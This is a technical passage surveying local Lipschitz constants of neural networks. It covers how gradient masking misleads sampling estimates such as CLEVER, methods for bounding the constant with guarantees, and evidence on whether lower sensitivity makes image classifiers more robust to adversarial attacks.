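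### Gradient masking

Sampled gradients are most misleading when a function is flat at most inputs and very steep at a few. Gradient masking means that gradients are small or uninformative at the measured point although a nearby input changes the output. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to produce it:

g(x) = 1 − 50[ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.2)]

Let g be the margin. Up to x = 0.1, both units are off and g is 1. Between 0.1 and 0.2, only the first unit is on, and g falls with a slope of −50. Beyond 0.2, the slopes of the two units cancel and g stays at −4. The gradient at x = 0 is 0, but g changes sign at x = 0.12, which changes the prediction.

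On the interval from −1 to 1, the true local constant is 50. The methods give very different answers:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Estimate around x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Power iteration, N rounds | about N | N | 0 |
| n random pairs | 2n | 0 | between 2.5 and 50 if a pair spans the drop |
| Gradient ascent on a pair, N steps | 2N | 2N | 50 if the starting pair spans the drop |
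| Largest of n sampled gradients | n | n | 50 if a sample lands on the drop, otherwise 0 |

The drop covers 5% of the interval, so fifty uniformly sampled gradients all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the network then looks flat. Random pairs of inputs detect the drop more reliably here, because two inputs on opposite sides of it have different outputs even if neither is on it. Both inputs of a pair land on the same flat part 46% of the time, so the probability that all of ten pairs do is about 1 in 2,200.

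More input coordinates make the problem much worse. If the input has d coordinates and g still depends only on the first, an attacker still has to move the input by only 0.12. But when a point is drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, its first coordinate is typically about 1/√d, because the squares of all d coordinates sum to at most 1. With 784 coordinates, a sample lands on the drop about once in 400 draws, and fifty samples all miss it 88% of the time. With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, a sample lands on it about once in 70 million draws. Even the 512,000 samples that CLEVER uses would then all miss the drop more than 99% of the time, and the score would be 1, which is the highest the radius allows and about eight times the true distance. Random pairs also lose their advantage, because both inputs nearly always lie before the drop.

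Weng and colleagues suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing. In this example, the score would probably stay at the same wrong value from the start.

A larger ball would reach this drop more often, but nearly all its samples would miss a steep region confined to the image's surroundings. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and fewer than one uniform sample in a trillion falls within 99% of the radius. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5 in their experiments, while Carlini and Wagner's attack moved images by only 0.37 on average on the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above. Practically all the samples were therefore more than ten times as far from the image as the average adversarial example. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) works with non-uniform samples, but any finite sample can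 miss a region that is narrow enough.

Masking also misleads attackers who follow the gradient, so it can make a weak defence look strong. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that such defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers who suspect masking usually have to design a stronger attack by hand, which can take a long time. The paper therefore proposes measuring the degree of masking, much as researchers use held-out accuracy to detect overfitting.

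### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In April 2018, Ian Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues had presented three months earlier, overestimates robustness when gradients are masked. He took an ordinary, vulnerable network and added a layer that rounds each input value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. This barely changes how the network behaves. However, the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so all the sampled gradients are zero and the network receives the highest possible score.

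CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. For a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, and all of them would have to miss the ramps, so the ramps could cover only a small fraction of a billionth of each step.

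Goodfellow also argues that masking can arise by accident. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a unit with an S-shaped activation can become so saturated that its slope rounds to zero. He cautions that CLEVER only estimates a bound. It does not detect this rounding, so someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that CLEVER uses logits and so avoids the saturation that occurs when a network converts them into probabilities. They also thought that sampling many random points would probably escape small regions with masked gradients. They described CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore correct for a staircase layer.

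The correction, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, uses the staircase in the forward pass but treats it in the backward pass as if it left the input unchanged, which is nearly true. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with 100 images. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the images as JPEG files. The scores fell by 19% to 28%, depending on the layer and the target class, whereas they should have risen if masking had still affected them.

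The same paper introduces a second version of the score for networks with second derivatives. This version uses the gradient norm at the input and the largest curvature in the ball, which limits how fast the gradient can change. On a CIFAR-10 network, its average scores were similar to the original ones for the runner-up class and lower for the other targets. It does not solve the masking problem, because the largest curvature also has to be estimated from samples. If the corners of the function g above were slightly rounded, all its curvature would lie in two regions even narrower than the drop.

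The experiment shows that CLEVER can work with a masking layer that its user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted this, writing that a user who knows about the staircase could remove it. He was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed. Using logits avoids saturation at the output, but units inside the network can still saturate. Random sampling may escape a small flat region, but it does not help when the flat region fills nearly the whole ball, as in the 3,072-dimensional example. That example is an ordinary ReLU network with no staircase layer to correct, and its backward pass returns the right gradient at every sampled point.

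## How can the constant be bounded with a guarantee?

Sampling can miss a steep region, so a certificate needs a proven upper bound on the constant. Researchers calculate these bounds from the network's weights instead of from measured slopes. Tight bounds take a long time to compute, and the quick ones are far too high for most trained networks.

### Why the exact value is hard to compute

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its local constant is the slope of the steepest piece in the ball. Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the ℓ2 constant is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to the other ℓp norms.

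Approximating the constant is also hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis proved this for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms by relating the constant to the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two. If the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, as the exponential time hypothesis holds, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description.

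For three-layer networks, *Parameterized Hardness* notes that work by Froese and colleagues implies a stronger result: even approximating the constant within an arbitrarily large factor is NP-hard. The argument applies a final ReLU to the output of a two-layer network g with g(0) = 0. If g is never positive, the resulting network is zero everywhere and its constant is 0. If g is positive somewhere, the constant is above 0. An algorithm accurate to within any factor must distinguish these two cases, and deciding whether g is ever positive is already NP-hard.

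The problem is hard even for a deep network with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves this by taking a list of logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables and giving each of the 2ⁿ settings of the variables its own interval on the input line. It then builds a network whose steepness on each interval is proportional to the number of conditions that the setting satisfies. The maximum steepness therefore gives the largest number of conditions that any setting can satisfy, and approximating that number to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, is NP-hard.

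These results concern the worst case and do not show that any particular trained network is hard. Jordan and Dimakis point out that solvers usually finish much sooner than the worst case suggests.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer under the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product.

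The first layer of the example network, f(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), turns x into the pair (x, −x), so it multiplies lengths by √2. The last layer has weights 3 and −1, so its norm is √10. The product of the two norms is √20, or about 4.47, while the true global constant is 3.

Part of the excess arises because the first layer's output always lies along (1, −1), while the last layer is most sensitive along (3, −1). Multiplying the matrices instead of their norms removes this part and gives 3 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 4. The rest comes from the ReLUs, because a slope of 4 would require both units to be on at once, and no x turns both on. The product of norms is also the same for every ball. Around x = −2 with radius 1, the true constant is 1, but the product is still 4.47.

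Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid bound for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. They still call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it needs only one spectral norm per layer. Power iteration, the usual way to compute these norms, approaches each one from below, so a strict guarantee needs a safety margin or a different algorithm.

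### Following the ball through the network

Bound propagation uses the ball to find out which ReLUs can change state. It has three steps:

1. Calculate a range that contains each neuron's input for every point in the ball.
2. Mark the neuron as on if the whole range is positive, off if the whole range is negative, and undecided otherwise.
3. Apply the chain rule from the output back to the input, with a slope of 1 for neurons that are on, 0 for those that are off and anything from 0 to 1 for those that are undecided. The largest gradient norm this allows is the bound.

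On the interval from −3 to −1, the first unit of the example network receives inputs between −3 and −1, so it is off. The second receives inputs between 1 and 3, so it is on. The gradient is therefore 3 · 0 + 1 = 1, and the bound is exact. On the interval from −3 to 1, each unit could be on or off. Considering the units separately allows any gradient from 0 to 4, so the bound is 4, although the true constant is 3.

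In a deep network, the ranges in the first step are usually wider than necessary, because an interval does not record how two quantities depend on each other. For example, if a number y lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places y − y between −1 and 1. The excess width grows from layer to layer and leaves more neurons undecided.

Fast-Lip and its successor RecurJac follow this procedure. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, tightens the third step. Suppose the derivative that reaches an undecided neuron from the layers above lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After it is multiplied by a slope between 0 and 1, the result can be anything in the same range. RecurJac uses only these two limits, which are 3 apart. Shi and colleagues use two slanted lines that depend on the incoming derivative and are 1.5 apart. They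 prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. The lines also preserve how each derivative depends on those in later layers, so terms that cancel in the network can cancel in the bound.

Branch and bound improves the bound further by dividing the problem into cases and taking the largest of their bounds. In the example, splitting the interval from −3 to 1 at zero gives bounds of 1 and 3, so the result is 3, which is exact. Shi and colleagues instead split on the state of an undecided neuron and leave the ranges of the other neurons unchanged. Here, that would still include the impossible case in which both neurons are on, so the bound would stay at 4.

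The table shows their average ℓ∞ bounds for 100 test images per dataset. The last column gives the radius, 10/(2L), that each bound would certify for a margin of 10. One brightness step is 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Certified distance in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 | 3.2 |
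| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 0.001 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 0.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 0.05 |

The product is 8 times as high as the new bound for the smallest network and more than 3,000 times as high for the largest. Even so, the new bound certifies less than one brightness step for every convolutional network. Nobody has computed the true constants of these networks, so it is unclear how much of this is due to looseness in the bound.

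Branch and bound lowered the average bound from 688 to 397 on the fully connected network, taking about 50 seconds per image. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branch and bound lowered the average only from 5,473 to 5,459. Shi and colleagues did not use the method on the larger datasets.

### Solving for the exact value

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact local constant for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It writes the network and its chain rule as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, two linear inequalities tie a to z:

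l · (1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u · a

The inequalities require z ≥ 0 when a = 1 and z ≤ 0 when a = 0. Similar inequalities multiply the derivative by a in the backward pass. The solver then searches for the input and on–off pattern with the largest gradient norm. Unlike bound propagation, it considers only patterns that some input can produce.

The guarantee holds for almost every ReLU network, but not for the example, because its two kinks coincide. At x = 0, the inequalities allow both units to be on, so the program would return 4. Changing the second unit to ReLU(−x − 0.01) separates the kinks, and the program then returns the exact constant, 3, on the interval from −3 to 1.

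Allowing a to take fractional values turns the problem into a linear program, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. It is much faster to solve and still gives an upper bound. For the shifted example it gives about 3.99, because both units can be almost fully on near zero.

The exact method, LipMIP, quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. Shi and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, it took 16 seconds and found a constant of 12.13, compared with 12.28 from bound propagation without splitting and 24.31 from the product of norms. With 64 neurons per layer, it did not finish in 1,000 seconds. A solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound, but the bound can be loose. With 128 neurons per layer, LipMIP's bound after 1,000 seconds was 457, while the product of norms gave 49 and branch and bound gave 29 within a minute.

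Exact values are still useful for testing other methods and for studying small networks. Jordan and Dimakis trained a network in several ways on synthetic data and computed its exact constant during training. Penalising the squared size of the weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, gave a higher constant than training without a penalty. Training on adversarial examples gave the lowest constant.

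### One inequality for all neurons

LipSDP bounds the global ℓ2 constant without tracking which neurons are on. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, derived it from a constraint that every ReLU satisfies. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δzᵢ be the resulting change in the input of hidden neuron i, and Δhᵢ the change in its output. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so Δhᵢ is a fraction of Δzᵢ, and

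Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

A network with one hidden layer has the form f(x) = W₁ ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. Its output changes by W₁Δh, and Δz = W₀Δx. Suppose there are a number ρ and non-negative weights tᵢ such that

‖W₁Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all Δx and Δh. For changes that the network can actually produce, the sum is never negative. It follows that ‖W₁Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is an upper bound on the constant.

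The left side is quadratic in Δx and Δh, so the condition is equivalent to requiring that the block matrix with rows (−ρI, W₀ᵀT) and (TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T) have no positive eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of the weights tᵢ. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. For deeper networks, the matrix has a block for the input and one for each hidden layer.

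For the example network, the best weights are 12 and 4, which give ρ = 16 and a bound of 4. The bound cannot be lower, because the condition does not contain the biases, so the bound must also hold for the network 3 ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has the same weight matrices. Both units of that network are on between −1 and 1, where its slope is 4.

Fazlyab and colleagues also allow T to contain terms that couple pairs of neurons, but this version does not give a valid bound. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its constant is 1. With a diagonal T, LipSDP returns exactly 1, while the product of norms is 2. With a coupling term, the matrix condition holds for values of ρ as close to zero as one likes. The coupled constraint assumes that

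(Δh₁ − Δh₂)[(Δz₁ − Δh₁) − (Δz₂ − Δh₂)] ≥ 0.

When x moves from 0 to 1, both neurons' inputs rise by 1, but only the first output changes, so the left side is −1. Syed and Hu require T to be diagonal, which restores the guarantee. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the version with all coupling terms gives bounds that nearly equal a simple lower estimate. The coupling terms can make these bounds smaller than the true constant, so the close match does not show that they are tight.

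Jordan and Dimakis also compared upper bounds with exact values on the networks they used to test CLEVER. The networks for ones and sevens had three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the regions were ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The networks for synthetic data had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and the region was a cube with sides of length 1.

| Method | Excess, ones and sevens | Time | Excess, synthetic data | Time |
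|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipLP | 39% | 0.2 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | 114% | 21 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of norms | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |

Fast-Lip was tighter than LipSDP on the digits and much looser on the synthetic data. A likely reason is that most neurons are provably always on or always off within a small ball, but not within a large cube. The norm also matters, because LipSDP bounds the ℓ2 constant. Converting the result to the ℓ∞ norm can multiply it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for the digits but only 3.2 for the synthetic data.

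### Faster semidefinite bounds

LipSDP takes too long for large networks because its matrix grows with the total number of neurons. The running time is polynomial, as Syed and Hu note, not exponential in the number of layers, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes it. It still rises steeply in practice. In Shi and colleagues' tests, LipSDP took 103 seconds for the synthetic-data network with 64 neurons per layer and did not finish in 1,000 seconds with 128.

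ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, replaces the large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so its running time grows in proportion to depth. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver because it gives all neurons in a layer the same weight and calculates that weight with a formula from the layers before it. For the example network, its bound is 4.24, between the product's 4.47 and LipSDP's 4. It is looser than LipSDP's because the best weights, 12 and 4, are unequal.

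Syed and Hu showed that ECLipsE-Fast is one member of a large family of valid formulas. One variant multiplies its weights by a factor between 0 and 2, where ECLipsE-Fast always uses 1. Another replaces the largest singular value with sums over matrix rows, which take less computation. The tightest formula for a given network is hard to predict, but because all of them are valid, a user can calculate several and keep the lowest result. On the example network, the best factor lowers the bound only from 4.243 to 4.236. Syed and Hu report consistent improvements over ECLipsE-Fast on the networks they tested.

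These bounds are all global. ECLipsE-Gen-Local also uses the centre and radius of the ball. At each layer, it bounds how sensitive every neuron's input is to the network's input and multiplies that bound by the radius. This gives a range for the neuron's input around its value at the centre, and the range limits the slopes that the activation function can have. For ReLU, the slope is fixed at either 0 or 1 if the range does not include zero. For tanh, an input range from 1 to 2 limits the slope to between 0.07 and 0.42. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never make the bound looser.

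The general rule is to use the smallest and largest slopes anywhere in the input range, but the printed formula for tanh uses only the slopes at the two ends. For a range from −1 to 2, it gives a maximum slope of 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. A bound computed with that formula would therefore not be guaranteed.

When all neurons in a layer are decided, the layer is linear and the algorithm merges it with the next one. The method therefore gives the exact value of 1 for the example network on the interval from −3 to −1. Its most accurate version gives 4 on the interval from −3 to 1, the same as LipSDP.

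Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks with five inputs, including a set with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, and on networks trained on MNIST. They report that it was several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods and tighter than global bounds. In very small balls, the bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. This is a useful check, but the problem is easy in such balls because nearly every ReLU is known to be either active or inactive throughout. The result is therefore weak evidence of tightness in balls large enough for an attacker to change many neurons' states.

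### How large can the network be?

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, applied a local bound to AlexNet and VGG-16, older ImageNet classifiers with about 60 and 140 million parameters. Their method multiplies together the local constants of the layers, leaving out neurons that output zero throughout the ball. Unlike the other papers, theirs defines the constant using only pairs of inputs that include the centre of the ball. For example, if a neuron's input is −2 at the centre and at most 1 in the ball, its output rises by at most 1 while its input rises by 3, so the ratio of output change to input change is at most 1/3.

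Shi and colleagues object that this definition does not cover the whole region. Their objection matters when comparing local constants, but not for certificates, which only limit how far the margin can fall as the input moves away from the centre. Avant and Morgansen report that their bounds on the smallest adversarial change are orders of magnitude better than those from the global product. However, the product is so loose for deep networks that even a large improvement on it can leave a very small certified radius.

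| Method | Result | Region | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | upper bound | all inputs | any size |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | ball | three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, in Jordan and Dimakis's comparison |
| RecurJac | upper bound | ball | six-layer convolutional, in software by Shi and colleagues |
| Shi and colleagues | upper bound | ball | six-layer convolutional, for Tiny-ImageNet |
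| LipMIP | exact, or an upper bound if stopped early | ball | exact for tens of neurons per layer |
| LipSDP, diagonal T | upper bound | all inputs | small fully connected |
| ECLipsE-Fast and Syed and Hu | upper bound | all inputs | fully connected; no solver needed |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | upper bound | ball | random, 25 layers of 60 neurons and larger; MNIST |
| Avant and Morgansen | upper bound for pairs that include the centre | ball | AlexNet and VGG-16 |

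Valid bounds can therefore be computed for much larger networks than useful bounds can. For ordinarily trained networks, exact values are feasible with tens of neurons per layer, and bound propagation can certify a small fully connected MNIST classifier against changes of a few brightness steps. For convolutional networks with only six layers, the best bounds in Shi and colleagues' tests certify robustness to changes of only a small fraction of one step. The semidefinite methods from 2025 reduce the computing time, but their tests on fully connected networks do not show that they close this gap. Language models are much larger, and their attention layers need separate bounds.

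Size is a smaller obstacle for designs such as LipNeXt, whose orthogonal layers keep the product of norms from growing with depth.

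## Do image classifiers with lower local sensitivity resist attacks better?

Image classifiers trained to resist attacks are usually far less sensitive around test images than ordinary classifiers are. Several training methods that lower sensitivity also raise accuracy under attack, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them. But sensitivity is a poor guide to which of two fairly robust networks resists attacks better, and it can fall without any gain in robustness.

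### Networks trained in different ways

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained networks in ten ways on several image datasets and compared their sensitivity with their accuracy under attack. For each test image x, they searched an ℓ∞ ball for the altered image x′ with the largest ratio

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

and averaged these ratios over the test images. The search takes ten steps of gradient ascent and always keeps the test image as one input of the pair, so each ratio is a lower estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

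The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss and cuts any pixel change that exceeds a set limit back to that limit. The limit was 0.031 (8 brightness levels) on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 (just over one level) on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine classes.

Two of the training methods add a penalty, one on the size of the loss's gradient and the other on departures from local linearity. Adversarial training uses images altered by an attack, and robust self-training (RST) combines the losses on original and altered images. TRADES penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the altered image, weighted by β. The table shows seven of the ten networks, with accuracies in per cent.

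| Training | CIFAR-10: sensitivity | Accuracy | Under attack | Restricted ImageNet: sensitivity | Accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 32,229 | 93.5 | 7.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 887 | 88.5 | 62.1 |
| Linearity penalty | 94.7 | 91.4 | 22.1 | 4,796 | 93.4 | 52.6 |
| RST, lowest weight on altered images | 20.7 | 85.1 | 39.6 | 452 | 92.0 | 79.2 |
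| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 288 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 2,145 | 92.3 | 79.9 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 201 | 88.9 | 82.1 |

The ordinary network is the most sensitive and the least robust on both datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity mostly correlates with accuracy under attack, but there are large exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 give almost the same sensitivity, yet the TRADES network classifies twice as many images correctly under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, that TRADES network is more than twice as sensitive as the gradient penalty network, yet its accuracy under attack is 18 points higher.

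The rank correlation between low local sensitivity and robustness is 1 if the less sensitive of any two networks is always the more robust, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For the ten networks under a stronger attack, it is 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.76 on Restricted ImageNet and 0.88 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between the robust methods and the rest. Among the seven networks trained with adversarial training, RST or TRADES, the correlations are only 0.11, 0.39 and 0.68. With so few networks, none of these three values is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance may have affected the rankings.

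One likely reason for the exceptions is that local sensitivity does not account for the margin, so a network with large logits can be both more sensitive and more resistant to attacks.

Evidence from larger collections of networks is scarce. Xu and Sivaranjani report local bounds and failure rates under PGD attacks for classifiers trained on MNIST, but results from small digit classifiers are weak evidence of how well the measure ranks modern networks.

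### When the gradients are misleading

The sensitivity search and PGD both follow gradients, so gradient masking can mislead both. When gradients are masked, they don't help find nearby inputs that change the output, and a network can look both insensitive and robust. This would make the two measurements correlate even if both were wrong.

Masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masking, and the paper developed attacks that can get around such defences.

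The paper also described typical signs of masking, and other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that some masked networks do not show these signs. They were particularly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network.

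Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with an attack that targets each rival class in turn. Accuracy under attack usually fell by 1 to 5 points, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This makes a weak attack a less likely explanation for the pattern, but the second attack also uses gradients. AutoAttack would be a better check because this standard set of attacks includes some that do not need gradients.

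### Inputs to the same network

Sensitivity might also predict which of a single network's inputs are easy to attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba tested this in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and public classifiers. They measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss's gradient, which is the dual norm for an ℓ∞ attack, and split the images by whether the network still classified them correctly after a ten-step PGD attack. Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of an image transformer.

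| Network | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average gradient norm | Where PGD fails | Where PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 35.0% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B | ordinary | 0.0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 56.2% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin-L | ordinary | 0.0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 59.6% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

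The average gradient norm is 50 to 100 times smaller in networks with adversarial training than in those without it. Within each adversarially trained network, the norm is 7 to 11 times larger on the images where PGD succeeds.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gradient of the loss also depends on how confident and correct the prediction is. With two classes, its norm equals the norm of the margin's gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, so a confident, correct prediction has a small loss gradient even if the margin is steep. The last column also includes images that the network misclassified before the attack, which make up 57% of the group for the adversarially trained Swin-B. Part of the difference in gradient norm therefore reflects whether the original prediction was correct rather than how well the input resists attack.

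The measure failed badly on the ordinary ResNet-50. Only 25 of the 10,000 images withstood PGD, and their average gradient norm was 0.03, about 100,000 times smaller than for the others. But AutoAttack fooled the network on all 25. The near-zero gradients probably left PGD without a useful direction, so the apparent robustness was due to gradient masking, even though nobody had designed the network as a defence.

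### Lowering sensitivity on purpose

Experiments that change sensitivity directly give better evidence of cause and effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on unaltered images to minimise

0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖gradient of the loss‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixel values. The penalty is proportional to a linear estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can raise the loss, so it approximates adversarial training without creating any adversarial images. The table gives accuracies in per cent under AutoAttack, and the computing needed for each batch of images.

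| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 8 |

The penalty raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 0% to 51.6%, even though the network was trained without attacked images. This is the clearest evidence that lowering sensitivity can make a classifier more robust. Masking is an unlikely explanation because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The gap between the penalty and adversarial training widens for larger attacks, as expected, since the penalty measures slopes only at the original image. The penalty also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 6 points.

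Gradient penalties had performed much worse in earlier studies, including the CIFAR-10 comparison above. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the poor results to ReLU. A ReLU network's slope can change abruptly at a kink, so a small gradient at an image doesn't limit the slope beyond the next kink. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with smooth activation functions and retrained it with the same penalty. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training, but with ReLU, ordinary accuracy fell sharply and accuracy under attack barely rose.

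The size of the gradient may not be the only thing that affects robustness. In another experiment, networks trained to concentrate their gradients on the edges of objects, without a penalty on the gradient norm, still became significantly more robust.

Adversarial training lowers sensitivity too, but it also changes much else about the network, so a comparison within one training method is cleaner. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to four robust training set-ups on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. In all eight comparisons, sensitivity and accuracy under attack moved in opposite directions. With TRADES and β = 3 on SVHN, dropout lowered sensitivity from 10.2 to 5.0 and raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. With RST on CIFAR-10, dropout raised sensitivity from 23.8 to 34.5 and lowered accuracy under attack from 41.8% to 40.2%. Sensitivity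 thus seems to predict accuracy under attack better within one training method than across methods.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that training for low sensitivity brought almost no benefit beyond MNIST in networks with an ordinary final layer. Replacing that layer with one that classifies an image by its distance to learned reference points helped more. On CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, it took more distortion to fool networks that had the new layer but no training for low sensitivity than networks that had the ordinary layer and that training.

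Lower sensitivity could also have a drawback when several models protect the same system. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) conjectures that lowering the Lipschitz constants of several models makes their decision boundaries more alike. An adversarial example that fools one model would then be more likely to fool the others, even though each model is harder to attack on its own.

### When the margin falls too

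A network can lower its local Lipschitz constant by shrinking its outputs, but this also shrinks its margin. On a small MNIST classifier, TRADES with β = 6 gave the lowest sensitivity of all ten methods, 2.9 compared with 8.8 for adversarial training. But it was less accurate than adversarial training, both under attack (93.7% compared with 97.2%) and on ordinary images. The TRADES penalty is zero for a network that gives every image the same output, so a high β favors small differences between outputs. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Yang and colleagues do not report margins.

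The same problem may explain a result in *The robust way to stack and bag* (Tholeti and Kalyani, 2022), which combined several networks to lower the local constant. On MNIST, three single convolutional networks fit the expected pattern, with accuracy under PGD rising from 29% to 80% to 87% as the estimated constant fell from 13.5 to 4.6 to 2.5. On CIFAR-10, combining networks with the recommended settings cut the constant from 17–19 to 7–8, but accuracy under PGD rose only from about 12% to just under 14%.

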